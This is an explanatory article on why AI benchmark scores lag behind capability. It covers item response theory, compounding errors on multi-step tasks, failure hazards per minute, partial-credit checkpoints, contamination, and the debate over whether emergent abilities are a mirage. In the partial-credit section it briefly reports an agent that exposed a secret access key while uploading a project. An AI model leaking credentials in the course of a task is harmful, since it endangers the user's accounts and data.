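# Threshold effects in AI benchmarks and the lag between capability and scores

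## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Researchers use it to compare AI systems and to track progress over the years. The score is usually a single number, the percentage of tasks the system passed, and it does not always change in proportion to the system's capability. In a threshold effect, gains in capability barely move the score until the system reaches some cut-off, after which a small gain moves it a lot. For example, a system can improve for months with little change in its score, then gain thirty points from one more modest improvement. The lag is the gap between a gain in capability and its appearance in the score, and researchers can measure it in months, computing power or units of capability.

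### Why capability has to be inferred

Capability means how likely a system is to succeed at a specified kind of task under specified conditions, including its tools, its time or computing budget, and the number of attempts allowed. An item is one question or task in a test. A fixed test uses the same items and scoring rule for every model, so a change in score cannot come from a change in the test.

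Evaluators can't observe a model's capability directly, so they infer it from a record of passes and failures. That record varies between runs, because language models choose their words partly at random and may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Concluding that a model reasons well because it matched the answer key on 90% of these problems requires assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, object that evaluators mostly leave those assumptions unstated. Plain averaging, for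 example, treats every question as equally informative about capability.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A score can serve as an estimate of either. People usually want to know the second, which is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. Two models can differ clearly on the test questions but not once the evaluator allows for the sampling.

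### The curve for a single item

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates capability and item difficulty together from passes and failures. Its simplest member puts both on one scale and gives the chance of a pass as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

where e is the constant 2.718. Only the difference between the two numbers matters. Take an item of difficulty 3. For a system of capability 3 the difference is zero, e^0 is 1, and the chance is 1/2. For a system of capability 5 the difference is two, e^−2 is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 comes to 88%. For a system of capability 1, e^2 is about 7.39, and 1/8.39 comes to 12%. Item difficulty is therefore the capability at which a system has an even chance of passing, guessing aside, and Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, locates it on the graph in just this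 way.

The same curve also gives a measure of a model's ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the ability of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct in natural science at 4.3, on a scale of demands from 0 to 5, because the fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success at that level of demand.

Now suppose that a developer's models gain one unit of capability every six months, starting four units below the item's difficulty. During the first year the chance of a pass goes from 2% to 12%. During the second it goes from 12% to 50%. Anyone looking at the chart would see progress take off in the second year, though the models improved at exactly the same rate throughout. (Researchers dispute whether equal steps on such a scale stand for equal amounts of anything, but the arithmetic does not wait on the answer.)

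The chance of a pass rises more steeply with capability on some items than on others. This steepness is called discrimination. In the two-parameter model that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies to language models, each item has its own discrimination, which multiplies the difference between capability and difficulty. A discrimination of 3 makes an item almost a threshold, because the chance of a pass rises from 5% at one unit below the difficulty to 95% at one unit above.

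The curve is an assumption, and real items may not follow it. Jo and Wilson caution that the theory was developed for human test-takers and treats their slips as random, whereas language models also fail systematically, for instance when someone rewords or reformats a question. An estimate of capability based on one fixed wording includes that bias.

### From items to a score

The expected score on a test is the average of these chances over all its items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write it as

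score = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

where n is the number of items, z₁ to zₙ are their difficulties and s(z) is the model's pass rate on items of difficulty z. Two separate things go into the score: how well the model does at each level of difficulty, and how many items the test happens to have there. The second is the test designer's doing.

Partchev's worked example has five items, with difficulties of −2.2, −1.5, 0, 1 and 2 (zero is only a conventional midpoint). The last column here is the average of the five curves.

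| Capability | Chance of passing one item of difficulty 0 | Expected score on the five items |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 5% |
| −2 | 12% | 22% |
| 0 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

Capability rises by two units from each row to the next, but the score rises by 17, 30, 29 and 15 points. Spreading the items out makes the score rise more gradually than it does with a single item, but still unevenly. Equal gains in capability produce equal gains in score only where the designer has spaced the items evenly, and no finite set of items can maintain this to the ends of the scale.

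### Where a threshold can enter

A threshold arises within a benchmark item when several things must all go right and the scoring rule gives no credit for getting most of them right. With a four-digit combination lock, someone who has worked out three digits is still locked out, just like someone who has worked out none. Tasks with many steps have this kind of threshold whenever evaluators use all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only if every part is right. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, while 20.9% used metrics that allow partial credit. These figures show how rarely designers reward a near miss, but not how often a threshold results, because many exact-match items have a one-word answer and few or no steps.

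The spread of difficulty across a benchmark's items can produce a threshold even when each item is ordinary. If a swimming club gives badges for 25, 50 and 1,500 metres, a child who goes from swimming 60 metres to 1,400 earns no new badge, even though this is nearly all the progress the badges cover. Sun and colleagues describe the same effect in benchmarks, where a model's score may barely change when the model improves substantially over a range of difficulty that contains few or no items.

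A cut-off on the total is applied after the marking. On a driving theory test with a pass mark of 43 out of 50, a learner who goes from 25 right answers to 42 fails both times, and one more right answer turns failure into a pass. The score rose steadily and only the result changed suddenly, so anyone who hears only the result will mistake the last right answer for the decisive one.

Differences in capability no longer show at the floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scale, just as a kitchen scale reads zero for both one pinch of saffron and two. Partchev shows that in the simple model, a score of zero corresponds to a capability of minus infinity and a perfect score to plus infinity, so the test cannot place the test-taker at all. The floor and ceiling need not lie at 0% and 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that uniform guessing on four-option questions already earns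 about 25%, and that errors in the benchmark can stop even an excellent model from getting full marks.

These causes can occur together. A benchmark can have multi-step items, most of them about equally hard, and also apply a pass mark.

### Other reasons why score and capability differ

In all these cases the test works as designed. If a single number can sum up capability, then, luck aside, a more capable system scores at least as high as a less capable one, though some systems tie and the differences in score don't match the differences in capability. People confuse three other problems with threshold effects, but those problems need different remedies.

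A benchmark score can understate what a model can do because of poor elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities through prompting, tools, further training or a larger computing budget, and a model that gets too little of these fails items it could have passed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention agents that fail a task they are fundamentally able to do because they run into a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a brittle button on a web page. A small computing budget can also lower scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than evaluators usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average on FrontierMath,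 a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nearly doubling it added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test for which the usual budget is already generous.

The two large gains call for caution because they varied greatly between models, the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and a run earned credit if any one of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned after each try whether it had succeeded, and 8.3 points without that feedback. Still, none of the gain came from a change in the model. Strictly, the results at two budgets describe two capabilities, since the definition of a capability includes the conditions. The mistake is to treat the small-budget score as the limit of what the model can do.

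Poor elicitation makes a score too low. The remaining two problems can make it run ahead of capability.

Test questions leak into training data in several ways. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, bloggers and teachers publish worked solutions, compilers of fine-tuning sets borrow similar questions, and some developers include test questions on purpose. Paraphrased questions get past filters that look for exact copies. A model trained on a test question may then recall the answer instead of working it out.

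It is hard to establish after the fact how much seeing test material in training adds to a score, so Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured it in an experiment. Singh built 2,048 small database and Python tasks with four candidate answers each, in which the right answer depended on an arbitrary pairing that a model could not work out through skill. One version of a model was trained on the pairings for half of the tasks and another version on the rest, so every task could be tested with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline at chance, and most of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded. Because skill could not help, the whole gain came from recall. Its size is specific to this set-up, in which each pairing appeared 64 times in training, so it can't be used as a general correction to published scores.

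*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and four base models in public use, meaning models not yet tuned into assistants. Some of them answered a test question and then wrote out further questions and answers from the same test, none of which had been in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. When every leaked item is marked wrong, its average over all the benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first of the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses 1.5 points. The adjusted averages could be too low, because a model could surely have solved some leaked items without having memorized them, or too high, because it may remember others that it did not recite. But a threshold effect alone would not reverse the ranking.

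Last, a test may measure the wrong thing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Part of that is luck, since random guessing on four-option questions would get 25% right, a third of a 75% score. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Although it could not read X-rays, it learned regularities in how the questions were written, and on held-out questions it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

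Answer options are another source of unearned marks. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) found that models scored well above chance on six video benchmarks without seeing any video. On one of them, EgoSchema, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% when given both the video and the answer options. When it had to answer in its own words, two automated judges passed only 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers. When another model matched those same answers to the nearest option, 73.9% were correct. Much of the drop in score therefore came from stricter marking, and any one of these figures alone could mislead a reader about how well the model understands video.

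## Tasks scored all or nothing

To file an expense claim, an office worker has to find the receipts, add them up, enter the right account code and press submit. A mistake in any of these steps can sink the whole claim. Suppose that a benchmark task has k such steps and that a model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that mistakes are independent, so that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs one. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and the chance of passing the whole task is

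pass rate = p^k

The middle column below shows the resulting pass rates for a 20-step task. The right-hand column shows how much of the task an average run completes before its first mistake.

| Accuracy per step | Pass rate | Share of steps completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 20% |
| 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 95% | 36% | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

On a 20-step task, raising the accuracy per step from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the pass rate, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70. At 90% accuracy, the average run completes eight steps before its first error, twice as many as at 80%, but seven in eight runs still fail. Researchers dispute how many of the sudden "emergent" abilities of language models come from this effect.

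Longer tasks require higher accuracy per step. To pass half its attempts, a model needs 96.6% accuracy on each step of a 20-step task and 99.3% on each step of a 100-step task.

### How far the score lags behind

The same reasoning gives the size of the lag. Suppose that the error rate per step falls smoothly with scale, for instance with the computing power that a developer spends on training:

error per step = a × S^−α

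where S is the scale, and a and α are constants. If α is 0.5, four times the scale halves the error. A one-step task reaches a target pass rate T when the error has fallen to 1 − T. With k steps and rare errors, the chance of at least one error is about k times the error per step, so the error per step has to fall to (1 − T)/k. Solving for S gives

scale needed for one step = (a / (1 − T))^(1/α)

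scale needed for k steps = (k × a / (1 − T))^(1/α)

The k-step task therefore needs k^(1/α) times the scale. With k = 20 and α = 0.5, that is 20², or 400 times. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) derives the same factor for answers with k fields that must all be correct.

If a developer multiplied scale by ten every year, a factor of 400 would mean a lag of 2.6 years. The factor is approximate and most accurate at high pass rates. The exact figure is 362 at a target of 90% and 215 at a target of 50%, where errors are no longer rare. The factor also depends heavily on α. If α were 0.25, the 20-step task would need 160,000 times the scale.

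Alpay and Alakkad also gave multi-part problems to a panel of language models. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until one system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. One crossing fits the prediction but isn't enough to confirm the size of the factor.

Someone who tests only short tasks gets the opposite impression. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how many steps, H, a model can string together before its pass rate drops to s. Since p^H = s,

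H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% accuracy the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. A test of single steps would show the improvement from 99% to 99.9% as a gain of only 0.9 points, which readers might mistake for stalled progress. To double the length of task it can handle, a model has to halve its error rate, from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, so each doubling adds less to its score on short tasks.

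### When mistakes are not independent

All of this assumes that mistakes on different steps are independent. If they aren't, the same average accuracy per step can give very different pass rates. A model that gets 95% of steps right on a 20-step task passes 36% of the time if its mistakes are independent. If instead it misreads the instructions in one run out of 20, gets every step of that run wrong and makes no mistakes in the others, it passes 95% of the time. If it makes exactly one mistake in every run, it never passes.

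In practice, mistakes seem to bunch together. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, on 140 tasks that each involve several Mac applications and have about four sub-goals. Using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved an average of 64.1% of the sub-goals. If it had missed them independently, it would have completed about 17% of tasks with four sub-goals (0.641⁴). It actually completed 48.6% of the 140 tasks, so multiplying the average success rate badly underestimates how many tasks this model completes. Some of the bunching probably occurs because certain tasks are harder than others, so the model misses several sub-goals in those and none in the easier ones.

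Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. Repairing half of them effectively halves the error rate, which at 95% accuracy per step raises the pass rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 60%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organization METR read transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. But in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks from XLANG Lab, every agent analysed still spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair.

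Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model does 19 of 20 steps with 99.9% accuracy but gets the remaining one right only 20% of the time. It passes the task in just under 20% of attempts, and nearly all further progress depends on that one step. The task then behaves like a single-step item, with hardly any compounding or extra lag.

### The risk of failing per minute

Most benchmark tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by how long they would take a person. The paper uses METR's results for 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and reasoning. In its model, an agent runs the same risk of failing, called the hazard, in every minute of that human time. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes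 two-hour tasks a quarter of the time, because doubling the length squares the success rate. High reliability is therefore limited to much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

METR's own figures fit a constant hazard only roughly. The task lengths for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. For every model, the fit implied that the hazard declined over the course of a task.

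A mixture of tasks can create the same appearance. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for a hard one. The agent completes 60% of the one-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would imply that it completes 36% of the two-hour tasks. It actually completes 45%, the average of 81% and 9%, even though its hazard is constant within each task.

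Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted are compatible even with a hazard that rises during a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape value of 0.53, though values below 1 normally indicate a declining hazard. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6.

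METR's results may not require a model in which each task is a chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much like a chess opponent's rating, and explains the results about as well as the chain model does. A smooth decline in success as tasks get longer is therefore weak evidence that mistakes compound.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. DeepSeek V3 passed 93% of the tasks that take a person up to five minutes. If its chance of failing were constant per minute of human time, it would pass at most about 17% of the tasks that take two hours or more, but it passed 80%. This is partly because some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes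 need only four to eight tool calls from an agent.

### Experiments that count the steps

Researchers get a clearer answer when they record every step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn, whose number the model had to add to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

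Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and they made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong totals. The largest models mostly overcame the effect of length but not of earlier errors. But for Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

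The researchers then put all the steps into a single turn and looked for the longest task each model could complete at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy per step were constant, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, which would be hard to distinguish by testing single steps. However, adding up numbers is an artificial task that involves none of the choices an agent faces in real work.

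Zhao tested whether a step stays equally hard when the task around it gets longer, using a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of this drop. For another open model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the shared steps by 31.5 points, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that.

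So p depends on k, and in this experiment a success rate measured on short tasks would overestimate success on long ones. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the 48-step task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate returned to the short-task level.

Khanal and colleagues saw a similar shortfall on more realistic tasks. Qwen3 30B passed 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% for tasks four times as long, but it passed only 22% of the tasks the researchers treated as four times as long. The short and long groups contain different tasks, so the longer ones may have been harder for reasons other than length.

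A constant error rate remains a reasonable first guess. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three possible shapes for the decline in success with task length, across 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, the p^k pattern, fits best in 28. In the other eight, strong models stay nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapse, an even sharper threshold than geometric decay produces.

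### What partial credit adds

The first version of OSWorld marked each task as a pass or a fail, which worked for tasks that take a person about two minutes. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a median of 1.6 hours. Pass/fail marking would give the same zero to an agent that made no real progress and to one that did most of the work but missed a final check. The designers therefore added an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which produce a partial score, and kept the completion rate as their main measure. These are some of the results when agents could take one action per turn:

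| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% |

From MiniMax M3 to Sonnet 4.6, the partial score rises by 19 points and the completion rate by only 4. From Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the partial score rises by 8 points and the completion rate by 10. This fits the p^k formula, which predicts that models make progress on the steps first and finish more tasks later. The evidence is weak, because the models come from different developers and a four-point difference in completion rate is only four tasks.

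Models with similar partial scores can also differ in how many tasks they complete. When agents could take several actions per turn, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and Opus 4.7 had 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. A model that finishes some tasks and fails badly at others can match the partial score of one that gets halfway through every task.

Partial credit distinguishes between low-scoring models that pass/fail marking can't tell apart. In MacAgentBench, two versions of UI-TARS, a model built to operate graphical interfaces, each completed two of the 140 multi-application tasks (1.4%). Scored by sub-goals, the larger version got 12.9% and the smaller one 8.9%. Both scores include some unearned credit, because some sub-goals only require the agent to leave existing files undamaged. Two models that couldn't operate the software at all still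 scored 4.9%. Subtracting that leaves roughly 8 points for the larger version and 4 for the smaller one.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints to score ten hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. In preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag in any exercise, so pass/fail marking would have given them all zero. The ten models in the main test scored between 5% and 35% on checkpoints. The researchers chose models under a price limit, so these figures don't show what the strongest systems could do.

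### Objections to checkpoints

Checkpoints may reward easy opening steps. In the hacking exercises, agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps, often by scanning the target for weaknesses, and then tended to get lost. A model could raise its score considerably by scanning better without getting closer to a full break-in. Higher partial scores indicate more finished tasks only if the remaining steps require the same abilities as the early ones. Designers can give critical steps more weight, as Khanal and colleagues did, but the weights are a matter of judgement and can affect how models compare.

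A list of checkpoints may also favour one route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from published solutions, so an agent that took a different route could miss checkpoints while making real progress, although they noticed no such case in the runs they checked by hand. OSWorld 2.0 reduces this problem by examining only the final state of the computer, but this can leave loopholes. It gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where an agent can get credit for a driving route if the checkpoints cover only the places along the way.

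Marking partial progress is harder than checking a final answer. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarize the log of each run and another mark the summary. The best pairing agreed with human markers almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When one of the three summarizing models wrote the summaries, agreement was below chance regardless of which model marked them.

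Small changes in a partial score can also be noise. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared agents' runs with and without access to a "skill", a package of instructions for a type of work. In 879 pairs of runs, the pass/fail result was the same with and without the skill. On a checklist of requirements, the score was more than 10 points higher with the skill in 20.9% of those pairs and more than 10 points lower in 18.7%. The skills may have helped in some cases and hurt in others, but ordinary variation between runs could produce similar results.

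An agent may meet nearly all of a task's requirements and still produce nothing the user can use. In one of the failed runs that Qin and colleagues describe, the agent had met all nine requirements according to the log, but the benchmark's own check rejected the file it had saved. Partial success can also do harm. An agent in OSWorld 2.0 uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key in the process. Someone who pays for finished expense claims gets no benefit from a model that reliably does 80% of each one. For that customer, the pass rate is the right measure, and a sudden rise in it is a real increase in the model's value, even if the model's accuracy per step has been improving steadily for years.

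## Whether sudden jumps come from the scoring rule

The dispute over sudden jumps goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training compute, scores for such an ability stay flat and then rise sharply. Wei and colleagues claimed that this change is abrupt and that nobody can predict it by extending the trend from smaller models.

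Arithmetic became the standard example of a sudden jump. On problems such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero in its smaller versions and well above zero at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. Flat scores in smaller models can be a misleading guide to how larger ones will perform. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

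Wei and colleagues pointed out that better data or methods can lower these thresholds, so they aren't fixed properties of the tasks. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to write out its working, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Current models can do all of these tasks easily, but the same arguments apply to any score that jumps.

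### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument has four steps:

1. As models grow, their chance of producing each correct token rises smoothly.
2. The metric either transforms that chance non-linearly or cuts it off at some point.
3. The metric is therefore enough to explain why the curve is sharp.
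4. So a sharp curve is no evidence of a sudden change in the model.

The first step rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write

loss per token = (N/c)^α

chance of the correct token = e^(−loss)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, the pass rate is this chance to the power L, which is the arithmetic of any all-or-nothing task. They compare it with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − chance of the correct token), which changes almost in proportion to the chance itself.

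If three successively larger models get each token of a five-token answer right 45%, 67% and 82% of the time, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.75 to 1.65 to 0.9. The share of perfect answers rises from 2% to 14% to 37%. The larger gain comes from the first increase in model size when answers are scored by edit distance, but from the second when they are scored by accuracy.

Multiple-choice benchmarks usually give full credit if the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other, and no credit otherwise. A tiny change in probability can therefore turn a fail into a pass on a single question. Across a whole benchmark, however, this rule produces a jump only if many questions switch from fail to pass at about the same model size, which depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

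### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, using the four versions then available to the public (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). They scored the same answers by accuracy and by edit distance. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, while edit distance improved steadily. When the researchers added more test problems, even the smallest model got some answers completely right, more often than by chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

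Both curves are based on the same answers, so the difference between them comes only from the metric. But four models are too few to show how smooth the underlying improvement was. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and a sudden change anywhere in that interval would look the same as a gradual one. Edit distance also gives credit for skills other than addition. A model that has learned only how long the answer should be gets about one digit in ten right by chance, and scores better than a model that hasn't learned the length.

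The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The researchers looked for jumps using an existing "emergence score", which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 1, 14, 27 and 40, the rise is 39, the typical step is 13 and the emergence score is 3. If they score 1, 2, 3 and 40, the typical step is 1 and the emergence score is 39. At most five of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks use showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-labelled list appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice marking.

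That percentage would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of those two metrics anyway, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't report how many did. They do point out that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations to search for a jump, so a few would probably turn up by chance.

They also took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice marking and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

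Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither can identify the right answer better than chance, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has stopped being overconfident. Du and colleagues estimate that on the four LaMDA tasks, only the largest model did better than an evenly spread guess. They had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores, but if their estimate is right, the smooth curves hide a threshold at the level of chance.

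For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen limit, the score jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved steadily when scored on one image at a time, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to get a whole set of images right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but not that metrics produced the jumps in language models. The argument for that depends on the first two tests.

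### Predicting a jump in advance

Even if some metric makes each curve smooth, a critic can still ask whether anyone would have chosen that metric beforehand. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li points out that the mirage argument doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. Li says the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

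Wei and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't tell from the loss at what model size the scores would take off. After the mirage paper came out, Jason Wei wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that a smooth substitute metric would matter a great deal if it could predict the metric people care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one that could. He noted that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, whereas nobody could predict some behaviours even from models trained with half the compute.

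To settle whether a sudden jump comes from the scoring rule, researchers need to predict the jump before it happens. Alpay and Alakkad propose rescoring a benchmark with a continuous measure, fitting a curve using only models below the threshold, predicting the model size at which the score will jump, and comparing the prediction with the result.

Forecasts have improved since 2023. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several methods, including one by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned smaller models on a task so that the jump came earlier, then used the shift to estimate where it would come without fine-tuning. The paper also describes DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models on 25 different bodies of text. Metrics based on probabilities made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the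 final compute. This is good evidence that continuous metrics from small experiments can help predict later results. But DataDecide is mainly for comparing training data, and predicting which data will work better is easier than predicting the model size at which a flat score will start to rise.

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared this order across 36 pairs of models. When an ability counted as present once a model scored 0.5, the average rank correlation between models was 0.86, where 1 means the same order. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score. The order in one model can therefore help predict the order in another, but how well depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

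### Abilities with no partial form

Wei's other reply is that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than a wildly wrong answer. A metric that gives credit for close answers may be smooth because it no longer measures the ability in question.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates this with an athlete. With training, the athlete can jump steadily higher, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. Both descriptions are accurate, but Barak concludes that emergence is not just a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of several hurdles in a row. People often can't list these hurdles before someone has solved the task, so they have no smooth quantity to track.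 A developer might predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve.

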